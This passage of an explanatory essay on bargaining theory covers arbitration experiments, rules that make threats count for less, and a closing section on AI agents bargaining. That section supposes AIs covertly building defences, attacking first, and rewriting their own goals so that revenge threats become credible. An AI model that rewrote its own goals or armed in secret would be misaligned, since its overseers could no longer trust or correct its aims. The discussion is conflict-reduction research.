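Conventional arbitration again led to fewer disputes than final-offer arbitration, though the difference was small and its statistical significance depended on how Dickinson analysed the data. The third procedure, combined arbitration, led to the most disputes. It follows final-offer rules if the fair award lies between the two offers and conventional rules if it does not. In theory this should draw both offers to 500, but the students' offers were no closer than under final-offer arbitration.

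Final offers averaged about 2.5 standard deviations apart, as the formula predicts for final-offer arbitration. This is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because people made similar offers under all the procedures, including the one where the theory predicted the offers would meet.

Dickinson attributes the disputes to optimism. In related experiments, players who wanted a low number expected an average award of 466, and those who wanted a high number expected 524. Each unit was worth half a cent, so the low-number player expected $1.17 from arbitration and the high-number player $1.12. Together they expected $2.29 from a pot of $2, so no division could give both players what they expected.

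Optimism is a less convincing explanation for why final-offer arbitration did worse. Dickinson argues that an optimist likes final-offer rules because he expects to win most of the time. But if the offers are 2.5 standard deviations apart and the awards are normally distributed, a player this optimistic would expect almost the same average payoff from both procedures. Final-offer arbitration would look clearly better to an optimist only if the offers were further apart or the optimism were of a different kind.

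Kritikos's more basic objection to these experiments was that the chilling effect depends on influencing the arbitrator, and bargainers cannot influence a computer that draws awards at random. Kritikos therefore used graduate students as arbitrators and showed them the record of each pair's offers. Fifty pairs of students bargained under each procedure. Each pair bargained once, over a sum worth about €13.

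| | Share of pairs in dispute |
|---|---|
| **No arbitration, both get nothing** | 8% |
| **Conventional arbitration** | 34% |
| **Final-offer arbitration** | 14% |

Much as critics of conventional arbitration feared, the arbitrators tended to favor players who opened with high demands. In 12 of the 17 conventional disputes, one player had opened with a high demand and the other with a moderate one. In 11 of those 12, the arbitrator gave the player with the higher demand more than half, an average of 151 out of 259 units before costs. Under final-offer arbitration, the arbitrators always chose the offer closer to an even split. Bargainers seem to have expected this, since about 80% of pairs split the money equally, compared with fewer than half without arbitration.

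These arbitrators knew only the size of the sum and the history of the offers, so an even split was the obvious standard of fairness. Wage disputes rarely have such an obvious standard. If the two sides disagree about what raise would be fair, they cannot both move towards the same figure, and final-offer arbitration might do less to bring them together. The experiment also produced only 24 awards.

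Dorobiala and colleagues found that the timing of the offers also matters. In most experiments, bargainers submit final offers only after talks have failed. Under the American Arbitration Association's default rules, bargainers exchange final offers two weeks before the hearing and can keep talking. Dorobiala and colleagues tested both timings with 204 students and a computer as arbitrator. One player in each pair knew whether the case was strong, with an average award of $3.75, or weak, with an average award of $1.75. The other knew only that a third of cases were strong, and made a single settlement offer. Going to arbitration cost each player 75 cents.

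Disputes occurred in 41% of rounds under conventional arbitration and 56% under final-offer arbitration when the players talked before exchanging final offers. When they exchanged final offers before talking, the rate was 37%, which was not distinguishable from the rate under conventional arbitration.

The high rate with talks first may have arisen because many opponents overlooked that a player with a weak case can gain by holding out. Under conventional arbitration, such a player should accept $1.00, the average award minus the cost. Under final-offer arbitration with talks first, the same player should hold out for $1.80, because an opponent who meets a refusal will mistakenly suspect a strong case and submit a generous final offer. More than a quarter of opponents' settlement offers were between $1.00 and $1.79, which would have been enough under conventional arbitration but was too little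 here.

The conflicting results therefore come largely from differences in study design. Final-offer arbitration did best when the arbitrator was a person whom greedy offers could influence, and worst when a computer decided and the final offers came too late to inform the talks.

Deck and colleagues tested a further change to the rules, in which the loser's offer sets the award. If the arbitrator thinks $50 out of $100 is fair and the loser has offered the winner only $30, the winner gets $70, so the loser pays for every dollar of exaggeration. Pairs settled 93% of the time under this rule and 75% under ordinary final-offer arbitration. A simpler way to encourage settlement is a non-binding recommendation. Dickinson (2014), in *Alternative dispute resolution*, reports that such recommendations reduced disputes even when they had no effect on the eventual award, probably because they made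 both sides more realistic.

### Do arbitrators follow the facts or the offers?

The chilling effect is serious only if arbitrators pay more attention to the offers than to the facts of the case. *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior* (Farber and Bazerman, 1984) tested this by mailing 25 invented wage disputes to hundreds of professional arbitrators, 64 of whom sent usable replies. In one dispute, workers at a radio company earned $8.44 an hour, management offered $8.56 and the union wanted $9.55. Each case also included the inflation rate, the raises that similar workers had won, local and national wages and the state of the company's finances. The arbitrators decided every case twice, once under conventional arbitration and once under final-offer arbitration.

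Farber and Bazerman assumed that an arbitrator first forms an idea of the appropriate award, y, from the facts alone. In final-offer arbitration the arbitrator picks the closer offer. In conventional arbitration the award is

γ × y + (1 − γ) × (an average of the two offers),

where γ is the weight on the facts. They found that γ was large and grew as the offers moved apart. The raises that similar workers had won had a particularly strong effect. The arbitrators also used nearly the same idea of an appropriate award under both procedures. In *Arbitrator Decision Making*, Bazerman and Farber conclude that parties can manipulate an award through their offers, but only to a limited extent, because arbitrators give extreme offers less weight.

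The arbitrators often disagreed with one another. Their conventional awards in the same case had an average standard deviation of about 1.75 percentage points. If two parties faced that much uncertainty about what an arbitrator would consider fair, the formula would put their final offers about 4.4 points apart.

Bloom (1987), in *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes*, criticised Farber and Bazerman's invented cases because the offers had nothing to do with the facts. In some cases, both offers were far too high or far too low. About a quarter of the conventional awards exactly matched one of the offers. Such matches are rare in practice, and they suggest that the offers did constrain the arbitrators, but Farber and Bazerman's statistical method made little use of these awards.

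Bloom instead took four real police disputes from New Jersey and sent different arbitrators the same facts with different offers. The results for the town of North Bergen show the effect.

| City's offer | Union's demand | Average award | Arbitrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 4.3% | 6 |
| 3.5% | 9% | 5.7% | 5 |
| 0% | 14% | 7.0% | 3 |

When the union's demand rose from 9% to 14% and nothing else changed, the average award rose by 2.7 points. Across all four disputes, a one-point rise in the average of the two offers raised the award by 0.88 points, and the facts of the disputes added almost nothing to the prediction. Because only 55 arbitrators decided a case, the true figure for the 0.88 estimate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.4.

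This does not mean that arbitrators ignored the facts. Only 8 of the 55 awards were exactly halfway between the offers, and the arbitrators almost always cited the facts to justify their decisions. Bloom suggests that they weighed the facts so differently that the effects looked like random noise. Bloom's offers were also based on real ones, so they already reflected much of what the facts implied. Farber and Bazerman's offers contained no information about the facts, so their arbitrators had more reason to rely on the facts directly.

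In 1996 New Jersey made conventional arbitration the default for police and fire pay, replacing final-offer arbitration, partly because people thought the old system favoured unions. Kong and colleagues used awards in real disputes from before the change to estimate how later cases would have gone under the old rules. They found that conventional arbitration more than doubled the expected gap between the two sides' offers, as the chilling effect implies. They also found that offers made under final-offer arbitration conveyed information about the right wage more than twice as precisely as those made under conventional arbitration.

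Conventional arbitration nevertheless produced awards closer to the ideal wage, because an arbitrator with less information could still choose a figure between two bad offers. Nobody can observe the ideal wage, so Kong and colleagues inferred it from a model of how unions, employers and arbitrators behave. This conclusion therefore depends more on the model than the evidence about the size of the gap does.

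### Can an employer gain by making itself poorer?

According to Bloom, the factors that New Jersey's law requires an arbitrator to weigh include comparable pay, the cost of living, the municipality's financial health and the employer's ability to pay. An employer with worse finances might therefore expect a lower award. Farber and Bazerman's arbitrators awarded 2 to 2.5 percentage points less when a company's finances were poor or terrible than when they were fair, but only about half a point more when they were good or excellent.

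In Nash's threat game, an employer that harms only itself gets a worse deal. An arbitrator who awards less when the employer is poorer can reverse this, because a lower award reduces the union's fallback and raises the employer's by the same amount. Suppose the employer destroys k of its own wealth before the talks, and this lowers the expected award by g. Under the equal-split formula, the settlement also falls by g, so the employer's net gain is g − k.

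A company that weakens its own finances to get a lower award is unlikely to recover the cost. On a payroll of $10 million, an award 2 to 2.5 percentage points lower would save $200,000 to $250,000 a year, and perhaps more in total if later raises build on the lower wage. But a company would usually have to lose far more than that before its finances went from fair to poor. A company whose finances are already close to poor has the best chance of gaining. One with good finances would save only about $50,000 a year by dropping to fair.

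This reasoning goes beyond what the experiments tested. Farber and Bazerman assigned the companies' finances themselves, and in their model they assume that the parties do not directly influence the facts. The students who bargained in the laboratory could not change the facts either. Farber and Bazerman described the radio company's financial outlook only as fair, without indicating who was responsible for it. An arbitrator who knew that an employer had caused its own difficulties might make no allowance for them.

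Employers also have cheaper ways to look poor. Just as a company can borrow before wage talks, a city could cut taxes or spend its reserves before arbitration. Residents would keep the money or enjoy what it bought, so k could be small. But the union could point out that the city had been able to pay until recently, and an arbitrator might count the taxes the city could still raise.

If arbitrators mostly split the difference, an employer can lower the award by lowering its offer, without harming itself. By Bloom's estimate, a city that lowers its offer by two points lowers the award by about 0.9 points. Bad finances would then help mainly by making a low offer look reasonable. Bloom noticed that the arguments in real cases never implied one exact figure and could support a range of offers, so a poorer city might be able to defend a lower range.

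A union could try something similar by accepting low pay under one contract so that its members look underpaid when the next one is arbitrated. Farber and Bazerman's arbitrators gave larger raises to workers who earned less than others in the same area or industry. The union would gain only if the later raises more than made up for the wages its members had given up.

Under final-offer arbitration, a small change in the facts usually makes no difference to the award. Suppose the employer offers a weekly raise of $87.50 per worker, the union asks for $112.50, and the employer's worse finances lower the median fair raise from $100 to $98. If neither side changes its offer, the union's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 42%. The average award falls by $2, but in 92 cases out of 100 the employer gets the same award as before. An employer that had made itself poorer to lower the award would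 benefit only in the other 8 cases, when it would save $25 a week per worker. *Final-Offer Arbitration Under Incomplete Information* similarly concludes that outcomes respond only crudely to the merits of a case.

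## Division rules that give threats less weight

A threat improves a party's deal only if the division depends on the disagreement point, which is what would happen if the parties reached no deal. Bargainers could therefore agree on a rule that makes the division less sensitive to the disagreement point, or an arbitrator could impose one. They could also exclude from the disagreement point anything that a party would do only to hurt the other.

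### Three rules and one threat

Suppose two farmers dispute 100 acres, and each one's payoff is the square root of the acres they get, so each extra acre is worth less than the last. If u₁ and u₂ are their payoffs, the Pareto frontier is the curve u₁² + u₂² = 100. If they fail to agree, each gets a payoff of 6.

A party's **ideal payoff**, W, is the most it could get from a deal that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement would. Here, each farmer could leave the other 36 acres, worth 6, and keep 64, worth 8. Three well-known rules use the disagreement payoffs and the ideal payoffs in different ways:

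- **Split the surplus.** Both parties gain the same amount over disagreement, so u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂.
- **Equal sacrifice.** Both fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount, so W₁ − u₁ = W₂ − u₂.
- **Kalai-Smorodinsky.** Both get the same fraction of the largest gain they could hope for, so (u₁ − d₁)/(W₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(W₂ − d₂).

All three rules give each farmer 50 acres. Now suppose farmer 1 can ruin farmer 2 without any loss, and makes a binding threat to do so if the talks fail. The disagreement point moves from (6, 6) to (6, 0), and farmer 1's ideal payoff rises from 8 to 10.

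| Rule | Payoffs after the threat | Acres after the threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Split the surplus** | 9.4, 3.4 | 88, 12 |
| **Nash bargaining solution** | 8.7, 4.9 | 76, 24 |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 8.6, 5.1 | 74, 26 |
| **Equal sacrifice** | 8, 6 | 64, 36 |

Farmer 1 still gains from the threat under every rule, but gains only 14 acres under equal sacrifice instead of 38. Under equal sacrifice, the threat affects the division only through the ideal payoffs. It lowers farmer 2's disagreement payoff by 6 units but raises farmer 1's ideal payoff by only 2, because a farmer who already has 64 acres benefits little from another 36.

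### When the parties pay for their threats in advance

In the farmers' example, the choice of rule only moves land from one farmer to the other. But if the parties spend resources on their threats before they bargain, the choice can make both richer or poorer. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two parties who dispute some land and know which rule they will use to divide it. Each first divides its workforce between making guns and producing goods. The guns determine each side's chance of winning all the disputed land in a war, and therefore the disagreement point. Because each additional piece of land is worth less than the last, both sides prefer a division to the gamble of war.

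If the parties are identical, they buy equal numbers of guns and each gets half the land under any of the three rules. The guns cancel out, and the parties lose the goods they could have produced instead. Anbarci and colleagues prove that the parties buy the most guns under the split-the-surplus rule, fewer under Kalai-Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Both parties are therefore best off under equal sacrifice.

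Equal sacrifice gives guns less weight than splitting the surplus does because the two rules treat the production lost to making a gun differently. When the parties split the surplus, a gun strengthens its owner's claim, while the lost production shrinks the surplus that both share. Under equal sacrifice, the lost production lowers the owner's ideal payoff, which directly lowers the owner's share. The gun helps its owner only indirectly, by lowering the rival's ideal payoff.

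Anbarci and colleagues suggest that diplomats' seemingly hypocritical statements against threats might help maintain a norm that threats should count for little, and so reduce arming without ending it. Japan's constitution, for example, renounces the threat of force, although Japan has had "self-defense" forces since the 1950s. The model shows the benefit of such a norm, but it is not evidence that these statements sustain it. The same reasoning applies to lawsuits, where the parties spend money on legal fees instead of weapons.

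The ranking can fail if the parties are very different or the disputed land is unimportant. The choice of rule then also affects who gets more land, and a party that does better under the rule of splitting the surplus may prefer it even though it leads to more waste. In the simulations, equal sacrifice was best for both parties unless they differed substantially, and neither of the other two rules was ever best for both.

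### Adding trade

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) extends the comparison to two countries that can trade after they settle. Each country starts with the same amount of a resource, such as oil, and spends some of it on guns. They then divide what remains, produce different goods from it and trade. A war would give the whole remaining stock to the winner and prevent trade.

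Suppose each country starts with 100 units, and trade makes an equal half of the stock worth 41% more. The model then gives the following results.

| | Spent on guns by each | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| **War** | 50 | 50 |
| **Split the surplus** | 41 | 83 |
| **Nash bargaining solution** | 37 | 90 |
| **Equal sacrifice** | 31 | 97 |
| **No guns, equal division** | 0 | 141 |

Equal sacrifice is again the best of the rules, but the countries still spend nearly a third of their resources on guns that cancel each other out.

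If trade at least doubles the value of half the stock, the equal sacrifice rule removes the reason to arm. Neither country would want the whole stock, because it would then have nobody to trade with, so each country's ideal payoff doesn't depend on how it would do in a war. Splitting the surplus can also lead to peace without guns when trade multiplies the value by between two and four, though an armed peace is also possible in that range. The countries always buy some guns under the Nash bargaining solution, so its advantage over splitting the surplus can disappear.

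Countries never benefit from war in this model, but the model covers only one round of bargaining. Garfinkel and Syropoulos caution that countries that settle today may have to arm again for the next negotiation, while a country that wins a war may eliminate its rival for good. War can then benefit a country, even though it destroys the gains from trade.

People may already give the disagreement point less weight than the theory does. *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013) reports an experiment in which bargainers responded only about half as much as predicted to changes in their own or their opponent's disagreement payoff. At that rate, the strike threat in the earlier 10-unit example would gain the union half a unit instead of one. Anbarci and Feltovich could explain the weak response by assuming that people care about each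 other's payoffs, but not by assuming that they are risk-averse. However, the experiment set disagreement payoffs at random, and people might respond differently to an opponent who had chosen to threaten them.

### Counting only what each side would do for its own sake

Switching among the three rules makes no difference when the parties can pay each other money. The frontier is then a straight line and the ideal payoffs are S − d₂ and S − d₁, so all three rules give party 1 (S + d₁ − d₂)/2. To give threats less weight in such cases, the parties have to change what counts as the disagreement point.

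One proposal is to use a Nash equilibrium even when the parties can commit to threats, which is where they would end up if they could not commit. The union with 10 units to divide would then get 4, the same as when it cannot bind itself to strike.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, by Johannes Treutlein, gives an example of how much this can matter. Player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column, and they cannot pay each other.

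| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Row 2** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If both act for their own sake, player 1 chooses row 2 and player 2 chooses column 2, so each gets 3. Starting from (3, 3), the Nash bargaining solution is (4, 4).

In Nash's threat game, player 2 threatens column 3 instead. Carrying out this threat would leave player 2 one unit worse off than at the equilibrium and player 1 six units worse off. The disagreement point becomes (−3, 2) and the deal becomes (2.5, 4.75), which the players can reach by choosing (2, 5) three-quarters of the time and (4, 4) otherwise. Player 1 gets less than the 3 they would have received if both players had acted selfishly without negotiating.

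Treutlein gives two reasons to doubt Nash's threat point. The threat point requires a player to commit to an action it would not want to carry out, and rational agents should perhaps refuse to give in to coercion. But the equilibrium also has a weakness when there are more than two players. In another of Treutlein's examples, players 1 and 2 have private projects that also benefit player 3, and if everyone acts alone the payoffs are 5, 5 and 15. Players 1 and 2 could instead pursue a joint project that gives them 8 each and leaves player 3 with 5. No deal can give players 1 and 2 8 each and also give player 3 the 15 it gets in the equilibrium, so players 1 and 2 would do better to leave player 3 out.

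They would not be threatening player 3 by doing so, since the joint project is in their own interest. Treutlein therefore suggests a different fallback, which is the best a player could do alone if the others, without wasting anything, cooperated in the way that was worst for that player.

A game can also have several equilibria. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. It is an equilibrium for either driver to swerve while the other drives straight, and each driver wants the fallback to be the equilibrium in which the other swerves. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (Diffractor, 2022), a pseudonymous forum post, proposes using correlated equilibria, in which the players may follow a shared random signal, as drivers follow a traffic light. These are easier to compute, but there are even more of them to choose from.

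### The CoCo value

The **CoCo value**, short for "cooperative-competitive", is a solution for two players who can pay each other. Kalai and Kalai illustrate it with two hot-dog vendors who can each sell at the airport, which has 80 customers a day, or the beach, which has 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If they go to the same place, they share the customers equally.

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
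|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 at the airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Vendor 1 at the beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Let M be the average of the two payoffs in a cell, and let D be half the amount by which vendor 1's payoff exceeds vendor 2's. Each cell then splits into two parts:

(M + D, M − D) = (D, −D) + (M, M).

The CoCo value splits a game into two parts. In the first the players are pure rivals, and in the second they want the same thing. It adds the minimax value of the first part to the maximum of the second. The vendors can earn at most $680 together, so the second part gives them $340 each. In the first part, both go to the beach, where vendor 1 is $200 ahead, so $100 moves from vendor 2 to vendor 1. Vendor 1 therefore gets $440 and vendor 2 gets $240. To reach these amounts, vendor 1 works at the beach, vendor 2 works at the airport, and vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160.

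This is the same as Nash's solution with money, (S + v)/2, where v is the value of the difference game. Kalai and Kalai (2013) report in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* that all the major solutions with variable threats coincide in this case.

The CoCo value therefore rewards destruction. According to Diffractor, a player who gains an option they don't care about, but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand $500. Diffractor traces this to the axiom that an extra option never makes a player worse off, one of five that Kalai and Kalai use to derive the value. But in Chicken, a driver whose car has no steering wheel does well because a sensible opponent will swerve, and adding a steering wheel makes that driver worse off. Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom by arguing that an arbitrator should not punish players for revealing what they can do.

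### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the **ROSE value** ("random-order surplus extraction"), which drops this axiom. One player commits to an action first and pays the other just enough to cooperate. The ROSE value is the average of the results when each player goes first.

1. Suppose vendor 1 goes first and commits to the beach. Vendor 2 could earn $100 by going there too. Vendor 1 makes sure that vendor 2 gets $100 for working at the airport instead, and keeps $580.
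2. Suppose vendor 2 goes first and commits to the beach. Vendor 1 could earn $300 there, or $240 at the airport. Vendor 2 pays vendor 1 $60 to go to the airport, which would leave vendor 2 with $140.
3. The vendors can still do better, because that arrangement earns only $440 in total. Vendor 1 therefore guarantees vendor 2 the $140, they switch places, and vendor 1 keeps the remaining $540.
4. Averaging the two cases gives $560 to vendor 1 and $120 to vendor 2.

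In general, let x be player 1's action and y player 2's, either of which may be a lottery. The most that player 1 can extract by going first is

X₁ = max over x of [max over y of (u₁ + u₂) − max over y of u₂].

X₂ is the same with the players reversed, and the ROSE value is

u₁ = (S + X₁ − X₂)/2 and u₂ = (S − X₁ + X₂)/2.

Now suppose vendor 2 can also sabotage vendor 1's stand, costing vendor 1 $200 wherever the two work. The table compares the deals when sabotage would cost vendor 2 $1 and when it would earn vendor 2 $1.

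| Solution | No sabotage possible | Sabotage costs vendor 2 $1 | Sabotage earns vendor 2 $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CoCo value** | 440, 240 | 340.50, 339.50 | 339.50, 340.50 |
| **Equal split from the equilibrium** | 440, 240 | 440, 240 | 339.50, 340.50 |
| **ROSE value** | 560, 120 | 560, 120 | 559, 121 |

Under the ROSE value, vendor 2 gains only the dollar that sabotage earns it directly. Sabotage would lower what vendor 1 could earn without a deal by $200, so vendor 2 could buy vendor 1's cooperation for $200 less. But it would also lower the total they could earn by $200, which cancels the saving. The equilibrium rule ignores sabotage that costs vendor 2 a dollar. If sabotage earns vendor 2 a dollar, however, vendor 2 would do it anyway, so the rule counts the whole $200 of harm.

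The ROSE value gives vendor 2 less than the CoCo value does, even when no sabotage is possible. If vendor 1 is at the beach, vendor 2 gains only $20 by going there instead of to the airport, but costs vendor 1 $300. Being able to do that much harm increases vendor 2's share under the CoCo value, but mostly not under the ROSE value.

Conditional threats can still work. If vendor 2 can rig the stand so that the $200 loss occurs only when vendor 1 goes to the beach, vendor 1 would accept less to go to the airport. This raises vendor 2's share by $30 under the ROSE value, compared with $80 under the CoCo value.

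The ROSE value can also disadvantage ordinary sellers. Suppose a baker has a loaf that is worth $4 to a customer and nothing to the baker, who can only hand it over or throw it away. The CoCo value gives each of them $2. The ROSE value gives the customer all $4, because the baker would gain nothing by throwing the loaf away. A baker who spent $1 on ingredients would have to agree on a price before baking to recover that money.

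### Who would agree to ignore threats?

A party that is good at making threats has little reason to accept a rule that gives threats less weight once it knows its strength. Under equal sacrifice, farmer 1 would get 24 fewer acres than under a split of the surplus. Identical parties who have not yet bought any guns would both want the rule, but whichever later became stronger would want to abandon it.

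The weaker side might still refuse to bargain on any other terms. Diffractor argues that a party picks a purely destructive fallback only because it expects the other side to give in. In Treutlein's example, if player 2 expects player 1 to insist on (4, 4) whatever happens, player 2 can only lose two units by threatening column 3. But if player 2 has already made a binding threat, player 1 loses 5.5 units by refusing the deal of (2.5, 4.75). A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* makes a similar point about Chicken. A driver can adopt a policy of going straight if bargaining breaks down, and has good reason to do so if the other driver will respond to it, but two drivers who both refuse to give in will crash.

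Even parties who want to ignore threats have to tell them from sincere fallbacks, which depend on preferences that nobody else can see. In the sabotage example, a difference of $2 in what vendor 2 gets from sabotage changes the equilibrium split by about $100, so vendor 2 has every reason to claim to enjoy it. The same commenter points out that agents might even change their preferences before bargaining, to move the equilibrium closer to Nash's threat point. (An agent might also change its goals in self-defence, by adopting a surrogate goal for threats to aim at.)

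The commenter also suggests basing the disagreement point on what actually happens when talks fail. For instance, an arbitrator could look at how often similar unions have gone on strike. But if a threat always succeeds, there are no failed talks to observe.

A party can also turn a threat into a sincere fallback by destroying its own alternatives. For example, once the union has let its members' other job offers lapse, striking may be what it would do for its own sake. A rule that counts only sincere fallbacks would therefore give the union a reason to let those offers lapse. It wouldn't have that reason under Nash's rule if it could bind itself to strike.

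## AI agents bargaining with each other and with people

Computer programs may be able to make commitments that people cannot, because another program can inspect their code. For this reason, some people expect advanced AIs to settle their disputes without destroying anything. In 2017 a user named cousin_it defended this view on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. cousin_it argued that because war wastes resources, sufficiently rational AIs would agree on the probable outcome of a war and divide the resources accordingly. They might do this by building a joint AI to pursue both their goals, gradually transferring everything they owned to it, and then shutting themselves down.

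### Paying for power that nobody has built

The argument resembles Fearon's model of war as a costly lottery. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the AIs was a "paperclipper", a stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. cousin_it suggested that if defeating the paperclipper would destroy X units of resources, its opponent should instead merge with it and spend X/2 on paperclips.

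A commenter objected that this would reward the paperclipper for making itself harder to defeat, so it would invest in weapons and defences, and the arms race could turn into a war. cousin_it replied that the paperclipper would not need to build anything, because the bargain would already take account of what each side would lose in an arms race or war. For example, if the paperclipper had a button that could destroy half of what its opponent valued, the merged AI would simply make more paperclips.

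Suppose the two AIs dispute 100 units of resources. Without a deal, they fight a war that destroys 20 units and that the paperclipper is certain to lose, so its opponent gets 80 and it gets nothing. The paperclipper could spend 5 units on defences that would make its opponent lose another 30 in a war. If the two split the surplus from a deal equally, they end up with the following amounts.

| | Opponent | Paperclipper |
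|---|---|---|
| **Paperclipper cannot build defences** | 90 | 10 |
| **Paperclipper builds them before the talks** | 75 | 20 |
| **Paperclipper would build them only if the talks failed** | 77.5 | 22.5 |

The last row supports cousin_it. Both AIs do better than if the paperclipper builds the defences first, because they save the 5 units. But the paperclipper can expect this deal only if it would have time to build the defences after the talks failed. If its opponent could attack at once, the paperclipper would get only 10, so it would have a reason to build the defences in secret before the talks. Its opponent would then have a reason to attack first, since that yields 80 and a deal with a fortified paperclipper yields only 75. So when power takes time to build, an arms race remains possible unless the AIs merge before either can start one.

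An AI that can rewrite its own goals may be able to improve its bargaining position without building anything. Suppose the paperclipper already has the button, and pressing it after losing a war would destroy 40 of its opponent's 80 units and lose the paperclipper 5. Pressing it would make no paperclips, so the opponent can ignore the threat. If the paperclipper rewrites its goals so that it wants revenge, the threat becomes credible, and its share of the deal rises by (40 − 5)/2 = 17.5 units. The opponent can respond by rewriting itself never to reward threats. If each makes its change before seeing the other's, they may end up in a war in which the paperclipper presses the button. The AIs could agree to bargain as if they still had their original goals, but neither can easily prove what those were.

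Another commenter recalled Fearon's conclusion that rational states fight mainly because they have private information or cannot commit themselves. Suppose one AI claims to have a secret military advantage but fears that revealing the advantage would waste it. In that case, cousin_it suggested, its rival could first commit to concede more if the claim proved true, and the two could then check the claim by an agreed procedure. But merely learning that an advantage exists may help the rival counter it, and the advantage might itself be a way of cheating on commitments. Bargaining between AIs was a very hard problem, cousin_it conceded, and people knew almost nothing about it.

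### What readable code changes

If one side in a negotiation can read the other's code, it can see what that program would do in every situation, including ones that never arise. Game theorists study this in **program games**, where each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 3 and leaves the other with 0, so each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose instead that each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Both get 2, and a player who switches to a different program gets at most 1, because the other program then defects.

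A bargainer could also use readable code to make a threat credible, instead of giving up its own alternatives. The union that let its members' job offers lapse did so to convince the firm that it would strike. A program committing the union to strike, which the firm could read and the union could not change, would have been just as convincing, and the workers would have kept their offers.

In June 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, published a more general model. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* divides the dealings between two AIs, Alice and Bob, into two phases.

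In the first phase, each AI chooses the program that will bargain for it. It can commit to a complete program or only to certain limits, such as never accepting less than 50%. It can also seek or avoid information about the other's commitments, or spend time developing better ways to commit. The second phase begins once each AI knows which program the other has chosen. The programs then report their demands and what they will do if those demands are incompatible. If the demands are compatible, the AIs divide the resource. Otherwise, each carries out its fallback, which may be to leave the resource alone or to fight.

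Such a program can adapt its demands to its opponent. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if Bob offers less. Alice can therefore exploit an opponent who would give in without fighting a firm one who wants only half.

Alice may also prefer not to know what Bob has committed to. If Bob expects her to find out, he may commit early to a high demand, hoping she will adjust to it. She can remove his reason for committing by making sure she can't learn of his commitment, like Schelling's bargainer who cannot be reached. The danger is that Bob may also prevent himself from learning what she has committed to.

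When agents can read each other's code, threats and promises are easier to believe, but this does not determine who gives way. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first player and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both players get nothing.

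Suppose the first player prefers slot 1, the second prefers slot 2, and both get nothing if their programs pick different slots. A flexible program might pick its owner's favourite slot unless the opposing program always picks its own owner's favourite, in which case the flexible program picks that slot too. If the first player thinks the second will probably submit a program like this, the first player's best choice is a program that always picks slot 1. The second player may reason the same way and submit one that always picks slot 2. Both players then get nothing, even though the programs can read each other perfectly, because neither program can change its choice.

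Delays in checking the other side's commitments create a similar danger. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Their commitments cross like the letters in Schelling's example. Making the demands conditional might not help, because an AI that promises to back down if it meets an incompatible demand gives the other side a reason to make such a demand.

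DiGiovanni's model leaves out private information, reputation and commitments that are only partly believable. But it does not assume that the AIs predict each other correctly or reach an equilibrium, so even very capable AIs may end up fighting.

### Giving threats a harmless target

AIs that may fail to agree can at least try to make failure less destructive. A **safe Pareto improvement** is a change in how agents bargain that leaves each at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. Unlike the ROSE value, it does not reduce what a threat can win. The parties make the same demands and concessions as before, but they gain because failing to agree does less damage.

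One way to do this is to adopt a **surrogate goal**, an added goal of little real importance that gives other agents something harmless to threaten. Tobias Baumann described the idea in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) illustrates it with an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob has handed the decision to an AI agent.

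1. Before any threat arrives, Bob gives his agent the extra goal of preventing Alice from burning her own money. The agent cares as much about her burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the advertisements.
2. Alice satisfies herself that the agent really has this goal. She can now threaten to burn $100, and the agent is as likely to give in as it was before.
3. If the agent gives in, Bob leaves the market, just as he would have done without the surrogate goal.
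4. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses $100, but Bob loses nothing.

Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and earn Alice $300, that the advertisements would cost Bob $500, and that the agent gives in 60% of the time. The surrogate goal reduces Bob's average loss from $380 to $180. Alice gains $140 on average with either threat.

Alice gains the same amount either way, so she has no reason to choose the harmless threat. Bob can give her a reason by having his agent treat her burning $95 as if she had spent $100 on advertisements, which saves her $5 whenever the agent refuses. He could instead make the agent less willing to give in to threats of advertisements, but this could backfire if Alice ignored the surrogate goal and threatened the advertisements anyway.

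Alice also has to believe that Bob's agent really has the goal. Once her threats can no longer hurt Bob, he would like his agent to refuse them all. If she suspects that he has arranged this, she will go back to making threats about advertisements.

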